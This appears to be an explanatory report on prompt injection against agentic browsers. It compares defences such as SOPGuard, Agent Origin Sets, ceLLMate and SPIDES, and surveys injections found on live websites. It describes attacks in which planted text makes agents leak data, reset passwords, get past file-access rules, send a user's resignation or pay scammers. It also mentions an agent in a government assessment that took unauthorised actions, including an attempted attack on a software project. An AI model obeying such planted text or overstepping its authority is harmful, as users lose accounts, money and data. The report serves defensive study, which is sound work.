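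Having the agent's own model look out for attacks does not ensure that it will resist them, because recognising an attack and resisting it are different skills. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it had correctly flagged that page as an attack in the classification test.

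### Labels that follow the data

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built alongside SOPBench, records where text came from and checks that record before the agent writes on another site. It does not try to recognise attacks.

Suppose a user opens their bank's website and asks the agent for their balance. SOPGuard stores the text the agent reads, labelled with the bank's origin. When the agent answers with the balance, SOPGuard prompts the model to identify which stored texts the answer draws on and copies their labels to the answer, here only the bank's. The user then opens a forum and asks the agent to reply to a thread in which an attacker has planted an instruction to include the balance. Before the agent types the reply, SOPGuard compares the reply's label with the forum's origin. They differ, so SOPGuard pauses the agent and shows a pop-up that names both origins, with Approve and Deny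 buttons.

A text can have several labels. If the agent adds up balances from two banks, the total gets both banks' labels. SOPGuard asks for confirmation if any label differs from the origin of the page where the agent is about to write. It would be simpler to give each new text the labels of every page in the session, but then even an ordinary forum reply would trigger a pop-up if the user had visited a bank's site earlier.

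When Wang and colleagues added SOPGuard to the open-source browser BrowserOS, the rate of unapproved data transfers between origins fell to 0.00 on their own benchmark. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the agent completed about as many of them as before. They tested only BrowserOS. Transfers that the user approves don't count as violations, so the result doesn't show how often a real user would approve a theft.

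SOPGuard is also less of a hard boundary than it first appears. Ordinary software compares the labels, but the backbone model decides which earlier texts a new text came from. Wang and colleagues scored these decisions with the Jaccard coefficient,

|O ∩ O′| / |O ∪ O′|

where O is the correct set of labels and O′ is the set that resulted from the model's answer. If a text came from the bank and an email account but has only the email label, the score is 1/2. GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955 with up to ten origins, while GPT-5.4-mini did somewhat worse.

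That average doesn't measure how many of the mistakes were dangerous. In the example, losing the bank's label would do no harm on a forum, because the email label would still trigger the pop-up. But if the text came only from the bank, losing that label would let the leak through. An attacker can try to cause this mistake by misleading the model about where the text came from. In 100 test cases, optimised attacks of this kind raised the violation rate only slightly and needed many more attempts, though Wang and colleagues accept that stronger ones may exist.

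### Attacks that stay on one site

In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that the same-origin policy is the wrong rule for an agent. Many ordinary tasks, such as collecting laptop specifications from several shops into an online notebook, have to move data between sites, and SOPGuard interrupts them. SOPGuard also would not stop attacks that stay within one origin. For example, a planted instruction on a shopping site could make the agent post the user's account details in a public review on the same site, or buy something the user doesn't want.

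Zverev and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, tested this on 28 linked websites they had built, with 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker could choose the model's output as soon as it read any untrusted text. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model.

This is consistent with the 0.00 that Wang and colleagues report, because SOPBench contains only leaks between origins and its attackers had to persuade a real model. The 53% to 73% shows how much protection SOPGuard would still give if the model resisted no attacks. A real model resists some, so the range doesn't estimate how often SOPGuard would fail in daily use.

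### Restricting sites and actions

In Chrome, Google's Agent Origin Sets list the origins that the agent may read or act on, which limits the sites a hijacked agent can reach. If the agent tries to go to a new origin partway through a task, a separate model decides whether that origin is relevant, as Parker explains. When the agent writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known, public addresses, because an address can contain private data.

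If a user asks for help with a recipe, the lists should keep a hijacked agent away from the user's bank. They offer less protection between sites that the task involves. An agent that needs to read email and post on a forum must have access to both, so it could still copy emails to the forum. The browser enforces the lists, but a model determines which sites are relevant, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how robustly it does this.

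The drawback is that the agent may stop when a task leads to an unexpected site, such as a small shop it finds halfway through a search. Google expected this and said it would adjust the design to reduce unnecessary friction.

Chrome has a second check, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, not the page. Google Cloud says it "vetoes the action instantly" if an attack tries to hijack the agent. Parker more cautiously calls it an extra layer of defence with less context than the main model. An attack that asks for something close to the user's request could therefore be hard for it to detect.

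*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) offers finer control, restricting individual actions within a site. A click that buys or deletes something normally results in a request to the website's server. Each site publishes a list that translates these requests into named actions, such as "place order", and a set of policies that allow or forbid them. If the user asks the agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for under $50, a model chooses the policies needed based on that instruction alone, before the agent reads any page. After the user confirms the choice, a browser extension blocks every request that the policies do not allow.

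To test *ceLLMate*, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts that attempted 12 attacker goals on the code-sharing site GitLab, such as deleting projects and stealing access keys. The scripts acted as though the attacker had complete control of the agent. The user had only asked the agent to comment on an issue or upvote it, and *ceLLMate* blocked all 12 attacks. This result is more durable than a low attack success rate because it doesn't depend on how well any model resists attacks. But each attack needed an action that the policies ruled out, so the test mainly confirmed that the blocking worked.

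*ceLLMate* can't stop an attacker from misusing an action that the policies allow. An agent with permission to comment on an issue could still put a private key in the comment. Other costs include the following:

- Loading a series of pages took 7.25% to 15% longer.
- The researchers had to describe 51 GitLab actions by hand, and a site would have to update such a list whenever it changed.
- The extension refuses a request such as "purchase a coffee maker", because it doesn't name a shop.
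- The models chose the right policies in at least 94% of tasks, but some of their mistakes gave the agent more access than it needed.

Blocking whole categories of site is simpler. Anthropic originally kept Claude in Chrome away from banking sites, which protected the accounts there but meant Claude couldn't help with them. Attackers can still target sites that aren't blocked. In Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, access to the user's email was enough to reset passwords and take over accounts on other sites, and few people would want an assistant that could never open their email.

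A separate profile, like the one Brave gives its agent, keeps the agent away from the logins in the user's main profile. Similarly, Atlas's agent mode could read personalised pages only after the user had switched it to a logged-in state, and that choice carried over to later tasks. A logged-out agent can compare flights but can't change an existing booking. Each account the user signs in to makes the agent more useful but also exposes that account to attackers.

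In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) argues for restricting the agent itself, through specialisation and limits written in code, because detectors make attacks less likely to succeed but do not eliminate any class of them. A tool that only fills in forms, for instance, would have no need to open email. Vardanyan's company sells a browser agent, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the results for BrowseSafe-Guard support his view of detectors. His approach would mean giving up the general-purpose assistant that most of these products are marketed as.

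### Asking the user

SOPGuard, Chrome and Claude in Chrome all rely on the user to approve some actions. This can work if the requests are rare and show exactly what is about to happen. SOPGuard's pop-up is fairly informative because it shows which site the data came from and which site the agent would write it to.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner doubt that users will pay enough attention. They cite research from 2007 to 2010, including work on phishing warnings in browsers and permission requests in Windows, which found that people do not reliably notice warnings or act on them. People also tire of frequent requests and start approving them out of habit. These studies are much older than browser agents, but conditions now may be worse. A user might see 499 harmless requests for each one that comes from an attack, and people use agents so that they don't have to watch every step.

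A confirmation request also can't protect the user if it never appears. Zenity reports that its attack worked even in Claude in Chrome's "ask before acting" mode. It doesn't explain how, but it describes its attacks as needing no human intervention, which suggests that nobody had to approve the harmful steps. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's demonstration, by contrast, Claude asked for confirmation even though they had told it to act without asking. Users evidently can't rely on the setting alone to predict when Claude will ask.

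Requests for approval are much more dependable when software triggers them, as Chrome does using a fixed list of sensitive sites. Chrome also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model never sees. But the user may still approve either request.

### Comet's local files

Perplexity's attempts to protect local files in Comet show that fixing a reported attack can leave its cause in place. Perplexity added a hard boundary, a rule that blocked the agent from accessing those files, and this stopped the original attack. Zenity got past it twice because the rule did not cover every form of file request.

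Perplexity's bug was in a filter, and a better rule could fix it. A browser that gave its agent no access to the file system would be far less prone to this kind of mistake. But even a perfect rule would protect only the files. Planted text could still steer the agent, and the attacker could target the user's email or passwords.

Zenity concludes that there is "almost always another way to the same destination" as long as agents follow untrusted instructions, but two bypasses in one browser can't prove a claim that broad. The attack on Atlas adds some support, because the agent never managed to press Amazon's final purchase button, yet the order went through by another route. A boundary that covers an outcome, such as any order placed without the user, is more useful than one that covers a single button or address format.

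### Hiding untrusted text from the model

The alternative that Zverev and colleagues propose to SOPGuard, also called SPIDES, comes closest to removing the shared cause. It keeps untrusted text away from the model that selects actions.

The user first lists the sites they trust. The operators of those sites mark which parts of each page are trustworthy and who may see them. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted. On a shop's page, the model sees the product name and price but only a placeholder for a customer's review, so an instruction planted in the review never reaches it. If the task requires the review, the model can send the placeholder to a second model, which can summarise the text but has no tools. The summary is also hidden from the first model.

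The main model can also reveal the review. From then on, SPIDES treats the agent as possibly influenced by an attacker, and the user has to approve any click or form submission on a trusted site. Similarly, once the model has seen private information such as a saved card number, the agent needs approval to send anything to a site that isn't allowed to have that information.

In the worst-case test, none of the 56 attacks succeeded against SPIDES. The agent completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model. The language model can still confuse data with instructions, but SPIDES limits the consequences, so the protection does not depend on the model getting better.

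The guarantee depends on correct labels. Every part of every page in the test was correctly labelled, but real websites would make labelling mistakes. SPIDES treats unmarked content on a trusted site as trustworthy and public, so if a shop forgot to mark its reviews, the model would treat them as the shop's own words. The prototype also works only with text versions of pages, while several current browsers use screenshots.

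### Which defences every browser could adopt

| Defence | What it guarantees | Main cost | Could a browser maker adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Nothing, but fewer attacks succeed | Some harmless pages blocked | Yes |
| Confirmation requests | Nothing if the user approves | Interruptions | Yes |
| Separate profile | No access to logins in the main profile | User has to sign in again | Yes |
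| Blocked categories | No access to the listed sites | No help on those sites | Yes |
| Agent Origin Sets | No access to origins outside the lists | Some tasks stop early | Yes |
| SOPGuard | A request for approval before labelled data reaches another origin | Pop-ups and extra model use | Probably, but tested only in BrowserOS |
| *ceLLMate* | No actions outside the chosen policies | Vague requests refused | No, websites must write the lists |
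| SPIDES | No unapproved harmful actions or leaks, if the labels are right | Some tasks fail | No, websites must label their pages |

Browser makers could introduce the first five on their own, and several already have. Extensions can't change how the host browser works, but they can still use detectors, confirmation requests and lists of blocked sites. SOPGuard would be harder to add to an agent that works from screenshots, because a screenshot doesn't record which origin each part came from.

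*ceLLMate* and SPIDES offer more precise protection, but only on websites that take part. Roesner and Kohlbrenner want browser makers to agree on common standards, which would at least spare each site from writing separate rules for every product. Even then, adoption could be slow. Meng and colleagues note that most websites took about two decades to adopt TLS, the standard that encrypts web traffic. They cite this as a reason not to wait for sites to build special interfaces for agents, but it also applies to their own proposal.

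## Is autonomous browsing inherently unsafe?

People who call autonomous browsing "inherently" unsafe may mean that no possible design is safe, that no useful design is safe, or only that current designs are not safe enough. There is a strong case for the third claim when tasks involve both reading strangers' text and using sensitive accounts. Nobody has shown that every useful agentic browser must be unsafe.

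Some possible designs for autonomous browsing are safe, unless "safe" means free of all risk, a standard that an ordinary browser also fails. For example, an agent could have no logins, read only a fixed list of public pages and be unable to submit anything. An attacker with complete control of it could make it give a false answer, but would have no account to misuse and almost nothing to steal.

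It is harder to say whether any useful design is safe, because people want agents that can shop, book travel and handle email. Whether current designs are safe enough depends on how much risk the user can accept. They could be safe enough for someone comparing kettle prices but not for a bank's employees.

### What critics, vendors and governments have said

In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, writing for Brave, called agentic browsing "inherently dangerous", but only "until we have categorical safety improvements", meaning improvements across all browsers. They asked browser makers to keep agentic browsing separate from regular browsing and to start it only when the user explicitly asks. They also promised a post on how Brave would offer agentic browsing to its own users, which suggests they thought a safe design was possible.

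In March 2026, Michael Bargury of Zenity said of the Comet attacks, "This is not a bug," according to SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026). In August, CTech quoted him as saying that the wider set of attacks was "not a bug we can patch away". He argues that the attacks exploit what the products are built to do, which is to read untrusted content and act with the user's access. Some vendors partly agree, having told Zenity that the behaviour was intended, but they disagree with him about whether it is acceptable.

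Roesner and Kohlbrenner call the current situation "a significant step back in terms of browser security" and recommend that users avoid agentic browsers "in the meantime". They expect better designs to be possible, and propose a separate agent for each origin, a record of where every piece of information came from, and a way to ensure that only the real user can take certain sensitive actions. As a precedent, they cite the change to running different sites in separate browser processes. Developers had to rebuild functions such as searching within a page so that they would not leak information, but users kept the search function and got a safer browser.

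Vendors have conceded that prompt injection may be a permanent problem. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) compares it to online scams and describes it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, makes much the same point about Google's office software. But neither company concluded that its product was too dangerous to use. OpenAI was optimistic about reducing the risk and wanted people to be able to trust its agent like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

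Two weeks before OpenAI's statement, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had also warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a complete fix might never come. He advises developers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of attacks. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". This rules out some uses of language models, but it doesn't rule out autonomous browsing as a whole.

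The NCSC and five other agencies, including two from the United States, gave stricter advice in May 2026. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The guidance covers AI agents in general, but it is hard to reconcile with letting an agent act freely in an employee's everyday browser, where the employee is already signed in to email and internal systems. It is also meant for the present. According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, it concludes that organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

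In August, the NCSC published interim advice while it worked on formal guidance. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* lists human oversight, sandboxing, access controls, monitoring and a way to stop an agent quickly. The advice followed incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. In July, a government-backed assessment had found 19 cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. In the most serious case, an agent tried and failed to attack an open-source software project. These incidents suggest that an agent could do harm even if it resisted every planted instruction, though they are not evidence about prompt injection itself.

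The software developer Simon Willison comes closest to claiming that no useful design is safe. In August 2025, he wrote that he strongly expected the whole concept of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". But in the same post he called CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, his favourite example of a credible approach to prompt injection. In CaMeL, a model plans the task from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text can influence the plan. Willison therefore leaves some room for safer agents, though perhaps not for the kind that browser makers were selling.

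### Instructions and data in one stream

The most basic argument for inherent danger starts from the fact that a language model's input has no boundary between instructions and data. Some planted text will therefore always get through, the argument goes, and an agent that can follow planted text is unsafe.

David C explains the problem by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a website's form and the site's database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never interprets that text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

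There is strong evidence that current models lack a boundary between instructions and data. It is less certain that some attack will always succeed, because a future kind of model might have one. David C himself writes only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

The argument that autonomous browsing is inherently unsafe is weakest where it infers that an agent is unsafe because its model can be fooled. Ordinary software can limit what a fooled model does. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into misusing its own. He advises developers to plan as if an attacker could directly use every tool the model can use, and to restrict those tools with software that doesn't rely on the model.

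His advice suggests judging an agentic browser by how much damage a stranger could do if they controlled it. A stranger could do very little with an agent that compares flights without logging in, but one with access to the user's email would let them read private messages, impersonate the user and reset the passwords of other accounts.

The history of SQL injection also shows that a reliable fix doesn't by itself make a technology safe. People first described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when many websites still lacked protection. It became rare only after a decade of data leaks led to better defaults. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches if developers add language models to most applications without planning for it.

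### The user's full authority

Another argument is that the agent works with the user's logged-in accounts, so an attacker who hijacks it gains access to them too. In Zenity's attack on Comet, for instance, the browser was signed in to the password manager 1Password. The hijacked agent could reveal the stored passwords and change the account's master password, although the attack used no flaw in 1Password.

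The best reply is that nobody has to give an agent this much authority. After Zenity's report, 1Password added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to require confirmation before filling in a password. Perplexity added stricter confirmation for sensitive actions and let companies disable the agent on sites they choose. The 1Password options and Perplexity's site controls can help even if the model remains as easy to fool, but only for customers who turn them on.

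A more general rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. David C calls this rule "attractively simple".

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a restaurant recommendation on a forum and email it to a friend. Once the agent has read the forum, the rule gives it only the rights of the strangers who post there, and they can't send email from the user's account. An instruction hidden in a post therefore couldn't make the agent forward the user's inbox. But the agent also couldn't send the recommendation unless the user approved the message or the software let the forum text into the email without letting it influence anything else. The agent's authority can be reduced, but some ordinary requests then need the user's help or a more complicated design.

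### Attackers need only one success

Willison has also argued that a filter that catches 99% of prompt injection attacks is "effectively worthless", because attackers will look for the 1% it misses and a single successful attack is enough to steal the user's private data.

This is right about a determined attacker who wants one person's files and can keep trying. For an attacker who wants to make money from many people, a defence can work without being perfect if it makes the attack unprofitable. Suppose that agents read the attacker's text N times, each reading leads to a successful attack with probability p, each success is worth v, and the whole attack costs c. On average, the attack makes money only if

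N × p × v > c

A filter that would be inadequate alone can be useful when something else limits the damage. For example, an attacker might spend $500 to plant text that agents read 100,000 times. If 1% of those readings lead to a successful attack, and each success is worth $100, the attacker takes in $100,000. A filter that stops 99% of the successes lowers this to $1,000, so the attack still makes a profit and Willison's criticism holds. But if the browser also limits purchases without approval to $5, the attacker takes in only $50 and loses money.

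OpenAI's comparison with scams suggests another reply, which is that a technology can be worth using without being perfect. People also fall for deception, but they still use email and online banking even though nobody has eliminated the risk.

The comparison with human victims offers limited reassurance because millions of users may rely on copies of the same model. An attack that works on one copy has a good chance of working on others, whereas people vary more in what they believe. An attacker can also buy the same product and practise on it in private, which is hard to do with a particular human victim.

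Vendors can also practise attacks on their own agents. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a language model to attack Atlas's agent. The attacking model could see how the agent would respond to an attack in a simulator and revise the attack before using it. It could also see the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers cannot see. In one attack it found, an email planted in the user's inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

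OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and released that version to all Atlas users. It gave no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. Zenity privately sent OpenAI its attacks on Atlas on 11 January 2026, 20 days after OpenAI described this work, and presented them publicly that August. Zenity may have developed them against the earlier version of the agent.

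### Do limits make agents useless?

The replies so far depend heavily on restricting the agent, which leads to the objection that a safe agent would not be worth having. People want an agent that can use any website, work in their accounts and finish the job while they do something else.

In its safety advice for Atlas, OpenAI told users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad requests such as telling the agent to review their email and do whatever is needed. But many people would like to delegate jobs such as sorting out an inbox without giving detailed instructions.

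How much usefulness the limits cost depends on the task:

| Task | Strangers' text? | Private accounts? | A limit that would reduce the damage | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices at several shops | Yes | No | No logins | Very little |
| Enter expenses on an employer's website | Usually little | Yes | Access to that site only | Little |
| Summarise an inbox | Yes | Yes | No way to send data or open links | The agent can't act on what it finds |
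| Book the cheapest flight | Yes | Yes, to pay | User approves the purchase | User must be available at the end |
| Answer email unattended | Yes | Yes | User approves every message | Most of the benefit |

These limits mainly stop an attacker from using a bad answer to steal something, but none of them prevents a false summary or a bad recommendation.

The objection holds for an agent that reads anything, can use every account and never asks before acting. As long as attackers can hijack the model, they can turn that agent against its user. But the objection doesn't apply to every useful agent. In tests of SPIDES, the design that hides untrusted text from the main model, no attack succeeded and the agent still completed most of the harmless tasks. This shows that a useful and much safer agent is possible, but the tests used correctly labelled websites, so they don't show that such an agent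 is ready for the open web.

Advice to avoid agentic browsers entirely is stricter than necessary for someone who compares prices without logging in. It is reasonable for someone who would otherwise leave an agent running in a browser signed in to their email, because researchers have repeatedly shown that such agents can be hijacked, and a compromised email account is hard to recover from.

### Planted instructions on the live web

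The attacks that Brave, LayerX and Zenity demonstrated were all tests by researchers. The danger to ordinary users also depends on the prompt injections people are planting on real websites, and so far most of these seem harmless or crude.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) is the most detailed survey. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 known prompt injection phrasings. After reviewing the matches to remove tutorials and news articles, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in every 124,000. The true number is probably higher, because a search for known phrasings misses new ones.

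Website operators had planted about 81% of these instructions on their own sites. Only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions, the route Brave used in its first attack on Comet. Many of the instructions target automated programs that collect data, not people's browsers. In a larger set of 15,387 instructions, which included results from two other search services, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, about 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was an AI, and about 1,500 to improve someone's reputation.

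Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often 13 models obeyed such instructions when asked to summarise a page. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input kept more of the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These low rates come from crude attacks on a summarising task and are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do to an agent with access to email.

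In April 2026, Google reported similar results from its own search of Common Crawl. It mostly found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. Google found few instructions aimed at stealing data and no significant number of advanced attacks. It concluded that attackers had not yet begun using the published research on a large scale.

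Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it did not publish the number of cases, so the increase could be from a very small base. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to lower their costs.

Both surveys missed some of the most important places to look for prompt injections. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and doesn't include private inboxes or calendars, but Zenity's attacks entered through an email, a calendar invitation and a comment on X.

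### From pranks to payment scams

Security companies have found more serious attempts. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases from live websites. Some instructions told agents to pay an attacker $5,000, make a donation or buy running shoes, and others told them to delete data. One page advertising a scam contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement.

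Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad-checking system in actual use. It generally couldn't see whether attacks worked, so it rated their severity by what they were meant to do. A hidden instruction to delete a database therefore counts as "critical" even if no agent would obey it. The most common aim, in 28.6% of cases, was to make the AI produce irrelevant output. In 14.2% of cases, the aim was to destroy data.

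The security company Forcepoint found another ten examples in April, including attempts to commit fraud and steal access keys. One of its researchers stressed that the impact depends on what the AI is allowed to do, and called a browser assistant "low-risk" if it can only summarise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*.

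Two campaigns reported in July look more like organised crime than pranks. The security company Zscaler found both, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In each, the attackers pushed fake websites up the search rankings so that agents would be more likely to visit them. One site imitated the documentation for a programming tool and contained instructions for agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one.

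Zscaler tested the sites on its own agent with 26 different models. Four models made the fraudulent payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site to be legitimate when they had no trusted information about the real one. When Zscaler provided the genuine site for comparison, no model made this mistake. This suggests that giving an agent trusted information can sometimes protect it as effectively as using a better model.

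The fake documentation suggests that criminals see agents as a source of money, but the four payments took place in Zscaler's tests, so they are not evidence of real victims. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents, which is further evidence of intent but not of success.

The findings from Khodayari and colleagues, Google, Unit 42 and Zscaler include no case of a person losing money or data because a browser's agent followed planted text. This is only weak evidence that no such victims exist, because these researchers examined web pages and ran their own tests, and could not see what happened in users' accounts. A hijacked agent also uses the victim's own login, so the theft can look like something the victim did. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of this with a fictional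 example in which an attacker approves payments through a company's agent and the records look legitimate.

Agents in ordinary use encounter planted instructions, since the BrowseSafe++ collection includes attacks from live websites. But those attacks rarely worked on recent models unless researchers adapted them. The shortage of known victims may therefore be due as much to weak attacks today as to the browsers' defences.
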